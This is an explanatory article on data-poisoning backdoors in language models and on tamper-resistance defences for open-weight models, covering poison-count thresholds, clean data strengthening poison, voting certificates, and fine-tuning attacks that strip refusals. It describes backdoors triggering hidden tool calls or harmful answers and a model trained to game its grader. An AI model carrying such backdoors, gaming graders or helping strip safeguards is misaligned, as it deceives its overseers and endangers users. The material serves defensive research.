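A backdoor can also activate falsely, producing its behaviour without the trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) uses two metrics for this. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves normally. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share for inputs containing a phrase that resembles the trigger. An attacker wants both to be high, since a backdoor that activates without its trigger is easy to notice.

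A well-hidden backdoor also leaves ordinary performance intact. Souly and colleagues compared a backdoored version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, with the original on eight standard benchmarks, and no score differed by more than one percentage point.

Persistence is the attack success rate after a later change to the model, such as further clean training or an attempted defence. Of the 65 poisoning papers reviewed by Fendley and colleagues, 23 looked at persistence through further fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues found that clean training weakened backdoors slowly, and at different speeds even when they had all begun with success rates near 100%. During clean training in one run, near-trigger accuracy recovered quickly while the backdoor weakened gradually, so for a while the extra training made the backdoor harder to find. A success rate measured just after poisoning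 is therefore a poor guide to how long the backdoor will last. Persistence also matters for the company's starting model, since *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports a backdoor planted in pretraining that still worked after fine-tuning.

### Number or share

If the company adds 45,000 clean examples to dilute 50 poisoned records, the poisoning rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. This makes the company much safer if the attack's success depends on that rate, but it doesn't help if success depends on the number of poisoned records.

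Earlier research mostly reported poisoning as a percentage of the training data. This made poisoning large models look impractical, because even 0.1% of a pretraining dataset is an enormous amount of text. Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by training models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model got 20 tokens of text per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it at random. This gave 12 combinations, and training the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text added another 12. They trained each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

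The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. To measure its effect, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test excerpts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, which is high for gibberish. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

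The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250, with the rise in perplexity exceeding 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack therefore worked on the largest model at a poisoning rate more than 20 times lower than on the smallest.

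"Near-constant" is a fair but rough description. The study tested only three counts of poisoned documents, so the end results place the threshold somewhere between 100 and 250. The strength of the effect also varied. According to Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 250 documents raised the smallest model's perplexity by about 240 and the other models' by roughly 400 to 500. Larger models also received more text, so most of the comparison cannot separate the effect of dilution from that of model size, and a larger model might learn more from each poisoned document. Extra runs with half and double the text help separate the two, because they varied the clean data fourfold at a fixed model size. The backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents each time.

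Souly and colleagues then resumed training Pythia from a halfway point, with a trigger that made it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The exception was that the model needed more poisoned examples when many were packed into the same batch. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps to learn a backdoor, and that a batch with many poisoned examples uses them all in a single step.

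Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. The data contained harmless instructions, poisoned examples (a harmful request with the trigger and a harmful answer), and as many harmful requests without the trigger as poisoned examples, each followed by a refusal. As the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack success rate for a given number of poisoned examples hardly changed. The models kept refusing when the trigger was absent or slightly wrong. The same held for GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface. These results are for poisoned examples mixed randomly into the data.

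Other fine-tuning studies also found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the number needed varied widely. *The 'Sure' Trap* reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. *SilentCall* (2026) planted a backdoor that makes an agent issue a hidden tool call (a command to another program). In 161 fine-tuning runs of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached the study's criterion of 90% attack success, even when those examples made up 49% of the data. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples, but showed no steady trend with the poisoning rate.

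The count can differ as much within a single study. On one task in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 100 poisoned examples gave at least 99% success in two attack scenarios, while variants of another scenario stayed below 8% at twice the poisoning rate. A near-constant count therefore means that adding clean data does not raise the number of poisoned examples a given attack needs, but that number is not 250 for every attack. Anthropic warns that harder behaviours, such as writing insecure code or ignoring safety training, may not follow the same pattern.

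Clean data does protect models in some cases. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data failed to produce a general backdoor in RLHF. It cites another in which a trait almost stopped passing from one model to another once 25% of the training data came from a model without the trait.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* offers a plausible reason. When poison is meant to change behaviour everywhere, every clean example counteracts it by showing the normal behaviour, but clean examples that lack a trigger don't contradict behaviour that appears only with the trigger. This explanation fits the second study better than the first, whose backdoor had a trigger. Reward modelling may explain the first study's result, since the poison has to corrupt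 the reward model before it can affect the language model.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can also turn almost harmless poison into a working backdoor. They call this homeopathic learning, after the pseudoscience in which dilution supposedly strengthens a remedy.

In the main experiment, researchers told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned an ordinary Qwen3-8B on the resulting lists, which contained no German. Earlier research on "subliminal learning" had shown that a model can pick up another model's traits from seemingly unrelated output, but this fine-tuned model always answered in English. When they added 100,000 number lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name to the training data, the fine-tuned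 model answered 72.0% of Michael's everyday questions in German, and none of anybody else's.

For four of their experiments, the table compares training on poison alone with training on a mixture. Each percentage is how often test inputs with the trigger produced the unwanted behaviour.

| Behaviour | Poison alone | Poison and clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0% (5,000 poisoned) | 72.0% (5,000 poisoned, 100,000 clean) |
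| Taking on a 19th-century persona | 8.1% (600 poisoned) | 71.9% (600 poisoned, 20,000 clean) |
| Giving misaligned answers | 6.7% (970 poisoned) | 15.7% (194 poisoned, 776 clean) |
| Misreading other digits as 7 | 9.8% (500 poisoned) | 60.5% (500 poisoned, 9,000 clean) |

In the persona experiment, the poisoned data were bird names from an 1838 book that have since fallen out of use, and the clean data were names from the same book that are still in use. The last row comes from a small image classifier that Clarke and colleagues trained to label any handwritten digit as 7 if it had a white patch in one corner. In neither experiment does one model learn from another's output, so the effect is not limited to subliminal learning.

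The misalignment experiment is the most relevant to safety. The poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the criterion used to grade its work, under a system prompt that asked it to do so. Developers use such "inoculation prompts" in the hope that the model will link the bad behaviour to the prompt and behave well without it. The clean examples were the model's own answers, from before fine-tuning, to similar tasks under an ordinary prompt. Clarke and colleagues then asked open-ended questions and had a language model judge the answers.

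Under the inoculation prompt, the untrained model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. This rose to 6.7% after training on poison alone and to 15.7% after training on a mixture with 20% poison. Under the ordinary prompt, the rate for the model trained on the mixture stayed at 4.5%. Under a system prompt that resembled the inoculation prompt but did not mention gaming, its rate was 9.5%, compared with 5.0% for the untrained model. Both training sets had 970 examples, so the mixture was more harmful even though it contained only a fifth as much poison.

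The longer training does not appear to explain the German result. Clarke and colleagues trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture had taken, and still got no German. Using 20 times as many poisoned lists without clean data gave at most 4.0% German. Training length also can't explain the misalignment and digit results, because every run in those experiments took the same number of steps.

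The effect of the poisoning depends heavily on the type of clean data. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions eliminated the German. In the misalignment experiment, replacing the model's own answers with general instructions lowered the rate from 15.7% to 9.7%, and replacing them with mathematics problems lowered it to 6.0%. The poisoning works best when the clean examples match the poisoned ones in everything except the trigger and the trait. The trigger is also necessary. Removing the names from all the number prompts reduced the German rate to zero in all nine settings, including some where it had exceeded 90%.

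Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael), so training could link the German to either. Let t be the share of the trait that the model links to the task and m the share that it links to the trigger. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, training amounts to choosing t and m to minimise

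n_p × (t + m − 1)² + (a + q × n_c) × t² + c × m²

The first term is small when task and trigger together account for the whole trait. The second penalises linking the trait to the task, and this penalty grows with the number of clean examples, which show the task without the trait. The number q, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent regularisation, a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The constant c is much larger than a because a name is a small part of a prompt, so the model must change a lot for the name alone to produce a large change in behaviour.

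Setting the derivatives with respect to t and m to zero gives

m = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

An everyday question from Michael contains the name but no number task, so the test measures only m. Clarke and colleagues chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With these values, 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones give an m of 0.03, because the model links the trait 30 times as strongly to the task as to the name. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples makes the task a poor explanation for the trait and raises m to 0.76.

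The formula also implies a minimum poison count. However much clean data there is, m cannot exceed 1 / (1 + c/n_p), which is 0.06 for 100 poisoned examples. In the experiment with 100,000 clean lists, German first appeared at about 500 poisoned lists. If the total size is fixed, the formula predicts that the backdoor is strongest at an intermediate share of poison, around half when the clean data matches perfectly and less when it matches more loosely. With 30,000 total examples, the German rate was 0% with no poison, 58.7% with 30% poison and 0% with 100% poison.

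The regression leaves some results unexplained. With these constants, the formula does not allow poison alone to raise m above 0.03. Yet Gemma-3-4b-it, a different small model, reached 74.0% German in one run on 100,000 poisoned lists without any clean data. The formula also omits the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. When Clarke and colleagues replaced AdamW, the usual optimiser, with plain gradient steps, Gemma never answered Michael in German. Whether the same poison works can therefore depend on the starting model and the training procedure.

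These results are hard to capture with a single measure of poisoning. The same 5,000 poisoned lists gave success rates of 0% or 72%, so the number of poisoned examples is not enough. The poisoning rate is not enough either, since raising it from 30% to 100% removed the backdoor. Reporting both would still leave out whether the clean data consisted of number lists or general instructions. A useful report therefore describes the clean data, the starting model and the settings, and gives success rates for several mixtures.

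These reversals are consistent with the formal definition. Worst-case harm can't fall as k grows, because an attacker who may insert 5,000 records can choose to insert only 1,000. Experiments normally measure only the success of one particular kind of poison, which can rise and fall as k grows.

The later experiments also do not directly contradict Souly and colleagues, whose fine-tuning data always contained as many untriggered harmful requests with refusals as triggered ones with harmful answers. Those refusals are the kind of contrast that strengthened the poison in the later experiments. The data they increased a hundredfold consisted of harmless instructions, which bear less on when to refuse. The refusals may already have provided enough contrast, in which case more clean data would make little difference. *SilentCall* is also consistent with this explanation, since its benign data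 kept the backdoor tied to its trigger.

The practical danger for the appliance company is testing data piece by piece. It might fine-tune a trial model on a suspicious batch alone, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by mixing the batch with its own clean support chats. It is unclear how often this would happen outside the laboratory. Clarke and colleagues used two small language models and poison they had built themselves, and the backdoor was far from reliable, with a misalignment rate of 15.7%. But testing the full mixture takes only one more fine-tuning run.

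### A certificate by partition and vote

A certificate against poisoning has to cover every dataset within the budget, including combinations of poisoned and clean records that nobody has thought of. The standard method manages this by limiting how much of the system any one record can reach:

1. The company splits its 5,000 examples into 100 separate shards of 50. A fixed rule assigns each record to a shard by looking at that record alone, so an inserted record cannot move the others around.
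2. It fine-tunes a separate copy of the starting model on each shard.
3. When an input arrives, each of the 100 models votes for an answer, and the answer with the most votes wins.

Suppose the models have to label an email as spam or legitimate, and they vote 70 to 30 for spam. An inserted record lands in only one shard. In the worst case it gives the attacker complete control of that shard's model and moves one vote from spam to legitimate. Nineteen inserted records can therefore turn 70 to 30 into 51 to 49 at most, and spam still wins. A twentieth could produce a tie. In general, with V₁ votes for the winner and V₂ for the runner-up, k changes to the dataset cannot alter the result if

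V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

The proof makes no assumption about how a poisoned record influences a model, so neither the dispute over counts and rates nor homeopathic learning affects it. The company's data doesn't have to be clean to begin with. If up to 19 of its records are already poisoned, the answer that won 70 to 30 would also have won without them. The company also doesn't need to know an attacker's trigger, because the votes are counted afresh for each input.

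The guarantee covers up to 19 insertions. If changing a record's text can move it to another shard, the guarantee covers only nine alterations, because each may affect two shards. It does not cover poison in the starting model, which all 100 copies share. Using more shards allows a larger k but leaves each model fewer training examples.

### From labels to sentences

Voting is straightforward when there are two labels, but 100 support assistants may well word the same answer in 100 different ways. Voting on one token at a time helps, but each token depends on those before it, so a certificate for the tenth token no longer applies if the attacker can change the third. Ghitu and Wicker address this by having all the models vote on each token before any of them continues. The certificate for a passage is then the smallest of the certificates for its tokens.

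They also distinguish two guarantees. *Stability* means the attacker cannot change the output. *Validity* means the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output, though harmless changes of wording remain possible. Suppose 70 models vote to start an answer with "Sorry", 29 with "I" and one with "Sure", and the company mainly fears "Sure". An attacker who changes 21 votes can make "I" win, so the answer is stable against only 20 changed votes. To make "Sure" win, the attacker must take 35 votes from "Sorry", so the answer is valid against 34. Their algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, computes this validity limit for any set of votes.

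Ghitu and Wicker tested validity on an agent that chooses among 150 software tools. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 shards of 100 and used LoRA to fine-tune a 1-billion-parameter model, OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, on each shard. The median certificate was 249 changed examples, or 0.5% of the data, which is close to the maximum possible with 500 votes. The combined system chose the right tool in 67% of cases, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. The certificate guarantees only that poison did not decide the vote, so it applies to wrong choices as well.

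Guarantees were harder to obtain for free text. Ghitu and Wicker used DPO to train three models with 1 billion to 4 billion parameters on a public preference dataset split into 20 shards. With one changed record, the basic method guaranteed on average only about the first six tokens of an answer, and with nine changed records it guaranteed less than one token. Validity, meaning that an attacker could not force a given harmful answer, lasted longer, for 20 to 25 tokens with one changed record and eight or nine tokens with nine.

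Certifying 100 prompts together gave better figures, on the assumption that the attacker has to succeed on many prompts with the same poisoned records. With nine changed records, the harmless stretch then averaged 21 to 23 tokens. This is less reassuring if the attacker targets only one prompt.

Voting also helped when the amount of poisoned data far exceeded the certified budget. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data with an existing attack that makes a model bring up a chosen name or brand. In the worst case, a single model did so 48.9% of the time, while the 20 models voting together did so 5.7% of the time. No certificate covers an attack of that size, so a better-designed attack might do more damage.

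Answering a tool request on a single graphics processor took 0.3 seconds with one model and 150 seconds with 500 models running one after another. Running them all in parallel would bring the time back to 0.3 seconds, but the company would need hardware for 500 models. Ghitu and Wicker also tried fine-tuning only the last three layers, so that the models could share the computation for the earlier ones. This was about six times as fast, but accuracy fell from 67% to 54% and the median certificate fell from 249 changed examples to 163.

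## Resistance to fine-tuning by a hostile user and how it is measured

Tamper resistance is how well a model's safeguards survive fine-tuning by a hostile customer of the model's developer. This customer chooses every training example, the learning rate and the number of steps, whereas an outsider who poisons a company's training data controls only some of the examples.

A data poisoner has to hide the attack because the company may inspect its data and test the finished assistant, but someone who fine-tunes open weights on a private machine does not. The defender also has fewer options with open weights. A company worried about poisoned data can filter it or combine the votes of separately trained models, but a developer that has published its weights can do neither. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by whether they act before release, during fine-tuning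 or afterwards. Only the first kind is available for open weights.

### The most harm an attacker can reach

Let θ be the released weights, and let C(b) contain every way of modifying them that costs at most b, counted in training steps, examples or money. Then

harm after tampering(b) = max over a in C(b) of harm(a(θ)), provided that ability(a(θ)) ≥ (1 − ε) × ability(θ)

Lower harm means better tamper resistance. This formula leaves out the company's dataset and training procedure, which were in the formula for poisoning, because the attacker now chooses both. Ability is a score on a general test, and ε is the share of that score the attacker may lose.

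Without the condition on ability, a tester can mistake a broken model for a dangerous one. Aggressive fine-tuning can destroy a model's knowledge along with its refusals, but its answers may still look specific and convincing to a judge. When Hossain and colleagues ran a search to maximise Qwen3-8B's harm score without this condition, the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, fell from 59% to 18%. They accept that some attackers may not care about general ability. For example, an attacker who only wants abusive messages probably doesn't need it.

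The defender's model must also be tested for ability. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that a developer could achieve perfect tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with noise, which would also make the model useless. They also limit the attacker's computing power. The attacker might run 500 steps of fine-tuning, but can't use a large fraction of the computing power used for pretraining, since anyone with that much could train a model without safeguards from scratch.

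### Conditions for an immunised model

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, proposed four conditions that a model should meet before anyone calls it immunised.

*Resistance* concerns the harmful training itself. The defender sets a threshold φ for acceptable harmfulness. Under strong resistance, the model stays below φ however many training steps the attacker takes. Under weak resistance, the attacker can eventually push the model past φ, but only after more steps than the budget allows.

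*Stability* requires the immunised model to do harmless tasks about as well as the original. *Generalisation* requires it to resist harmful data the defender has never seen. That data might come from the same domain as the defender's data or from a different one, as when a defender immunises a model with toxic text and an attacker fine-tunes it on harmful questions and answers.

*Trainability* requires that the model can still learn harmless tasks in about the usual number of training steps. Rosati and colleagues make this condition optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune is still protected. But if the appliance company can't teach the model about dishwashers, it has an innocent reason to try to get around the defence.

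Strong resistance and trainability are hard to combine because harmful and harmless fine-tuning both use gradient steps and differ only in the data. Rosati and colleagues suggest that cryptography might provide strong resistance by preventing unauthorised changes to the weights. Training-based defences have mostly aimed at weak resistance.

### Simulating the attack while training the defence

Adversarial training against hostile prompts looks for a bad input, trains on it and repeats. The same idea works for tampering if the inner search is a fine-tuning run. Tamirisa and colleagues built a defence this way and called it Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). Its main use was to keep a model from regaining knowledge useful for weapons:

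1. The developer applies an ordinary safeguard that scrambles the model's internal representations of the dangerous material. Fine-tuning could easily undo this safeguard on its own.
2. A program copies the model and attacks the copy with 64 steps of fine-tuning.
3. The program measures a tamper-resistance loss on the attacked copy. This loss is low when the copy remains very uncertain about dangerous text.
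4. It computes the gradient of that loss at the attacked weights and uses it to update the original weights.
5. A second loss, on harmless text, keeps the original model's predictions and internal representations close to what they were.
6. The program repeats steps 2 to 5 with different simulated attacks, 750 times in all.

In symbols, the developer looks for

min over θ of { λ₁ × average over simulated attacks of [ tamper-resistance loss(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ × harmless-text loss(θ) }

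where λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between safety and usefulness. Step 4 takes a shortcut. The exact gradient would have to track how each of the 64 attack steps depends on the starting weights, which is expensive, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift of the weights.

The choice of tamper-resistance loss strongly affected the results of Tamirisa and colleagues. Rewarding uncertainty kept the simulated attacker's loss high throughout the attack. When they instead maximized the attacker's own loss, the model learned to make it explode in the first few steps, after which the attack recovered.

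Llama-3-8B-Instruct was tested on multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge, where guessing scores 25%. The table gives accuracy on these questions after fine-tuning, averaged over up to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The last column gives accuracy on unrelated subjects before any attack.

| Subject | No defence | Best rival defence, attacked | TAR, attacked | Unrelated subjects, no defence → TAR |
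|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

TAR's results were striking in 2024, but an average over attacks understates the danger, since an attacker can use whichever one works best. Some parameter-efficient attacks succeeded, as did some attacks with learning rates unlike those in the simulation. The model also lost an average of 10.6 percentage points on unrelated knowledge, well short of stability. A version of TAR for protecting refusals was much less effective. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

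### Resistance that depended on the random seed

An earlier version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but the current version claims only hundreds. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) first appeared between those versions, in December 2024. It re-examined TAR and Representation Noising (RepNoise), a defence that pushes the model's representations of harmful questions towards random noise. The RepNoise paper had reported that the defended model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

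Qi and colleagues reran the attack used to test RepNoise with the original code, data, settings and harmfulness classifier. They changed only the order of the training examples, trying five random orders where the original test had used a fixed one. At two learning rates, the most successful of the five runs made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one after the same attack. The published figure was reproducible, but it came from a single order, and results varied widely between orders. As with jailbreaks, an attacker can keep trying until one run succeeds. TAR also failed under some random seeds in a test almost identical to the original.

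They found four other ways for an evaluation to mislead:

- A different implementation of the same fine-tuning attack can give a different result.
- So can a slight change to the attack's settings, such as its learning-rate schedule.
- A small change to the prompt template used in testing can reveal harmful behaviour that the original template missed.
- The defence can have side effects that the chosen benchmarks don't measure.

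Qi and colleagues also found that methods meant to make a model "unlearn" information often leave that information easy to recover. A model may therefore score low on a quiz about dangerous topics and still retain the knowledge being tested.

The problem extends beyond RepNoise and TAR. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that papers on defences often describe resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the best result outside testers have confirmed is resistance to several hundred fine-tuning steps.

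The two figures use different units, which exaggerates the gap. Each step processes a batch of examples. Some of TAR's original tests used a batch size of 64, so 300 steps would cover 19,200 examples. For TAR, the gap is still real because the original claim was in steps. Any claim about resistance should state the number of steps and the batch size, and preferably the amount of computation.

### TamperBench

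Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to make such tests harder to pass by luck. They attacked 21 open-weight models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters in nine ways. For each pair of model and attack, an automatic search tried 40 configurations of settings such as the learning rate, for a total of 7,560 trials. They reported the highest StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1, among configurations that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by at most 10% of its starting value.

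Two of the attacks used harmless data to imitate a careless customer. Six used harmful data in different forms, and one altered the model's internal representations while it ran, without changing its weights. The most effective attack was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes the model on harmful examples that contain a jailbreak. It scored highest on 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Plain fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.82 when it updated all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA, so an attacker gains little by adding the jailbreak.

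Every model reached a worst-case score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 billion to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90.

Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, lowered scores in the Qwen3 family but generally raised them in Llama 3. Averaged over the malicious attacks, the post-trained Qwen3-4B scored 0.76 and its base model 0.84, with similar gaps at other sizes. The increase in Llama 3 was clearest at 1 billion parameters and only slight at 3 billion and 8 billion. Hossain and colleagues examined the parts of the score to find out why the families differed. After tampering, the post-trained Qwen3 models refused more often than their base models and gave worse answers. Post-trained and base Llama 3 models refused about equally often, but the post-trained ones gave better answers. A high score after tampering can therefore reflect how well the model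 already answered questions, rather than weak safeguards.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added a defence. Three of the defences made little difference: circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and ReFAT, which simulates the removal of refusals during training. Developers had designed some of these to resist hostile prompts. CRL, an extension of circuit breakers, lowered the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but left the average after malicious attacks at 0.85.

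TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, the largest improvement of the five. But it cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. About 8 of those 27 points came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. TAR's advantage may come partly from the test's ability condition, which allows an attack to lower the model's MMLU-Pro score by at most 10%. With TAR, that is less than two points, or about ten of the test's 560 questions, whereas an attacker on the undefended model could lose more than twice as many.

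Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, judged TAR more harshly, using a different measure. They checked each model every 100 steps during 500-step attacks and multiplied its safety (the share of questions about dangerous biology that it got wrong) by its ability (its average accuracy on three general tests). Their score is the average of this product over the whole attack. Unlike a single test at the end, it distinguishes a model that holds out for 400 steps from one that fails after 50.

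TAR came last of 11 models with 0.145, compared with 0.316 for an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B. Random guessing among four options would score about 0.19 (0.75 × 0.25), so the TAR model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Small differences in this ranking mean little, because each test had only 100 questions.

Hossain and colleagues then added seven defences to each of three 8-billion-parameter models, using the settings the original papers recommended. No defence withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Two reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, yet malicious attacks still produced average harm scores of at least 0.70.

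The recommended settings may have been meant for weaker attacks, so Hossain and colleagues also tuned two of the defences against an attack of at most 64 steps with 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, tuning a defence called Booster lowered the harm score after this weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength LoRA attack, no tuned defence kept the score below 0.82. Some defences therefore work against attacks limited to a few steps and little harmful data, but few determined attackers would stay within those limits.

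### A simulated attack that can be reused

TAR simulates only 64 steps because it needs new attacks for every update of the defence. Longer simulations would make training very expensive. PATCHER, a method introduced in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), gets around this by using each simulated attack many times:

1. The developer copies the current model, with weights θ, and fine-tunes the copy on harmful examples for 300 steps.
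2. The developer subtracts the old weights from the new ones. The difference δ, called the attack vector, records how the attack moved every weight.
3. For the next 1,000 steps, the developer trains the model on safe answers to harmful requests, using the loss ½ × loss(θ + δ) + ½ × loss(θ). The model therefore has to answer safely both as it is and with the attack vector added.
4. The developer returns to step 1 with the improved model, and goes through the loop 15 times.

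This takes 4,500 attack steps and 15,000 defence steps, whereas running a new 300-step attack for every defence step would have taken 4.5 million attack steps. In one comparison, PATCHER's training took 2.25 hours, while ordinary safety training took one hour.

The mathematical argument for PATCHER concerns the error in the defender's gradient, meaning how far it departs from the exact gradient of the safe-answer loss after a real attack. If the simulated attack has T_train steps and the real one T_test, which is at least as many, then

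relative error ≤ η × [M₁ × T_test + M₂ × G × (T_test − T_train)] + smaller terms

Here η is the learning rate, M₁ and M₂ limit how quickly the gradients of the harmful and safe losses can change, and G limits the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one. Longer simulations shrink the second term. Reusing an attack vector for k steps adds an error proportional to η² × k, which is small when η is small.

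The proof assumes that the real attacker uses the same data and learning rate as the simulation, and no defender can rely on that. In practice, extending reuse from 500 steps to 1,000 raised the attack success rate on one benchmark from 11.0% to 18.2%.

The tests of PATCHER mainly used Qwen2.5-1.5B. The default attack fine-tuned all the weights for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 mathematics problems. The table compares PATCHER with ordinary safety training under this attack and several variations. Each figure is the average success rate over three sets of harmful requests.

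| Attack | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| Harmful examples from Toxic-DPO, another data set | 57.5% | 48.1% |
| Learning rate five times as high | 79.9% | 64.4% |
| Different optimiser (RMSProp) | 55.7% | 44.9% |
| DPO before ordinary fine-tuning, two settings | 46.8%, 40.7% | 44.6%, 42.1% |
| Default, on Llama3-8B | 76.8% | 46.0% |

PATCHER helps a good deal when the real attack resembles the simulated one and much less otherwise. The benefit nearly disappears when the attacker uses DPO, which directly lowers the probability of refusals. Adversarial training is known to have this limit with prompts, and here it applies to learning rates and loss functions. PATCHER's developers suggest simulating a wider range of attacks, as TAR did.

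The default result also depends on the judge. The table uses scores from Qwen3-Max, which show PATCHER cutting successful attacks by 59%. When four other language models judged the same experiment, the reduction was only 22% to 27%, mainly because they found far fewer harmful answers from the model with ordinary safety training. One student's labels agreed reasonably well with Qwen3-Max, which supports the larger figure, but a single labeller isn't enough to settle which figure is right.

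The default attack is also mild by the standards of a hostile customer, who has no reason to include 800 mathematics problems. Its 2,000 steps use batches of four and so process 8,000 examples, while 300 steps at a batch size of 64 would process 19,200. TamperBench's published results do not include PATCHER, so PATCHER's resistance to a 40-trial search by outsiders remains unknown.

### What a delay is worth

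Researchers who build these defences can reply that the defences never needed to be unbreakable. Casper and colleagues accept that fine-tuning for long enough on enough data will undo any safeguard, and say the practical aim is to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently difficult. Qi and colleagues allow that existing defences may make attackers use more resources in some cases. They compare a good safety claim to the rating of a safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, not that it can't be opened.

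The argument is sound in principle, but the delays achieved so far are cheap to overcome. According to Casper and colleagues, even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting harmful data might be a bigger obstacle, though probably not when the attacker's goal is to remove refusals. In preliminary TamperBench runs on models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, 64 harmful examples were enough. Attackers can also download a model that someone else has already fine-tuned to lack safeguards. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 such models on Hugging Face.

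Delaying an attacker is probably more useful when the safeguard is the model's lack of knowledge, since the attacker then has to teach it something new. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data. In the same talk, Casper said that this resisted tampering about ten times better than earlier defences added after pretraining.

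Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering training data works for whole scientific fields but not for simpler tendencies such as refusing harmful requests, and they cite a study in which one version of filtering failed on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. A model trained without material on a topic can also answer questions about it if the user supplies a textbook. More generally, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with fewer resources.

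Imperfect defences may help most when there is no attacker. In TamperBench, CRL gave no measurable protection against malicious fine-tuning, but it reduced the harm from benign fine-tuning by about a quarter. That would be of some use to the appliance company, where the risk comes from a careless curator rather than an attacker who runs 40 trials.

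## Attacks that belong partly to training and partly to use

Some attacks do not fit cleanly into the division between attacks on training and attacks on the finished model. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use this division in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, but they also list retraining on a small amount of poisoned data among jailbreaks, presumably because it serves the same purpose as a jailbreak prompt.

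Such attacks can be classified by whether they change the model's weights, whether their effect outlasts the hostile input, and who supplies the hostile material. An ordinary jailbreak comes from the user, leaves the weights unchanged, and has no effect once the hostile input is removed. Poisoned fine-tuning data comes from an outsider, changes the weights, and has an effect that lasts after training. Many attacks combine these features differently.

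### Backdoors need a poisoned model and a trigger

In a backdoor attack, the model learns a behaviour during training, and an input containing the trigger later activates it. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that people also call backdoored models "sleeper agents".

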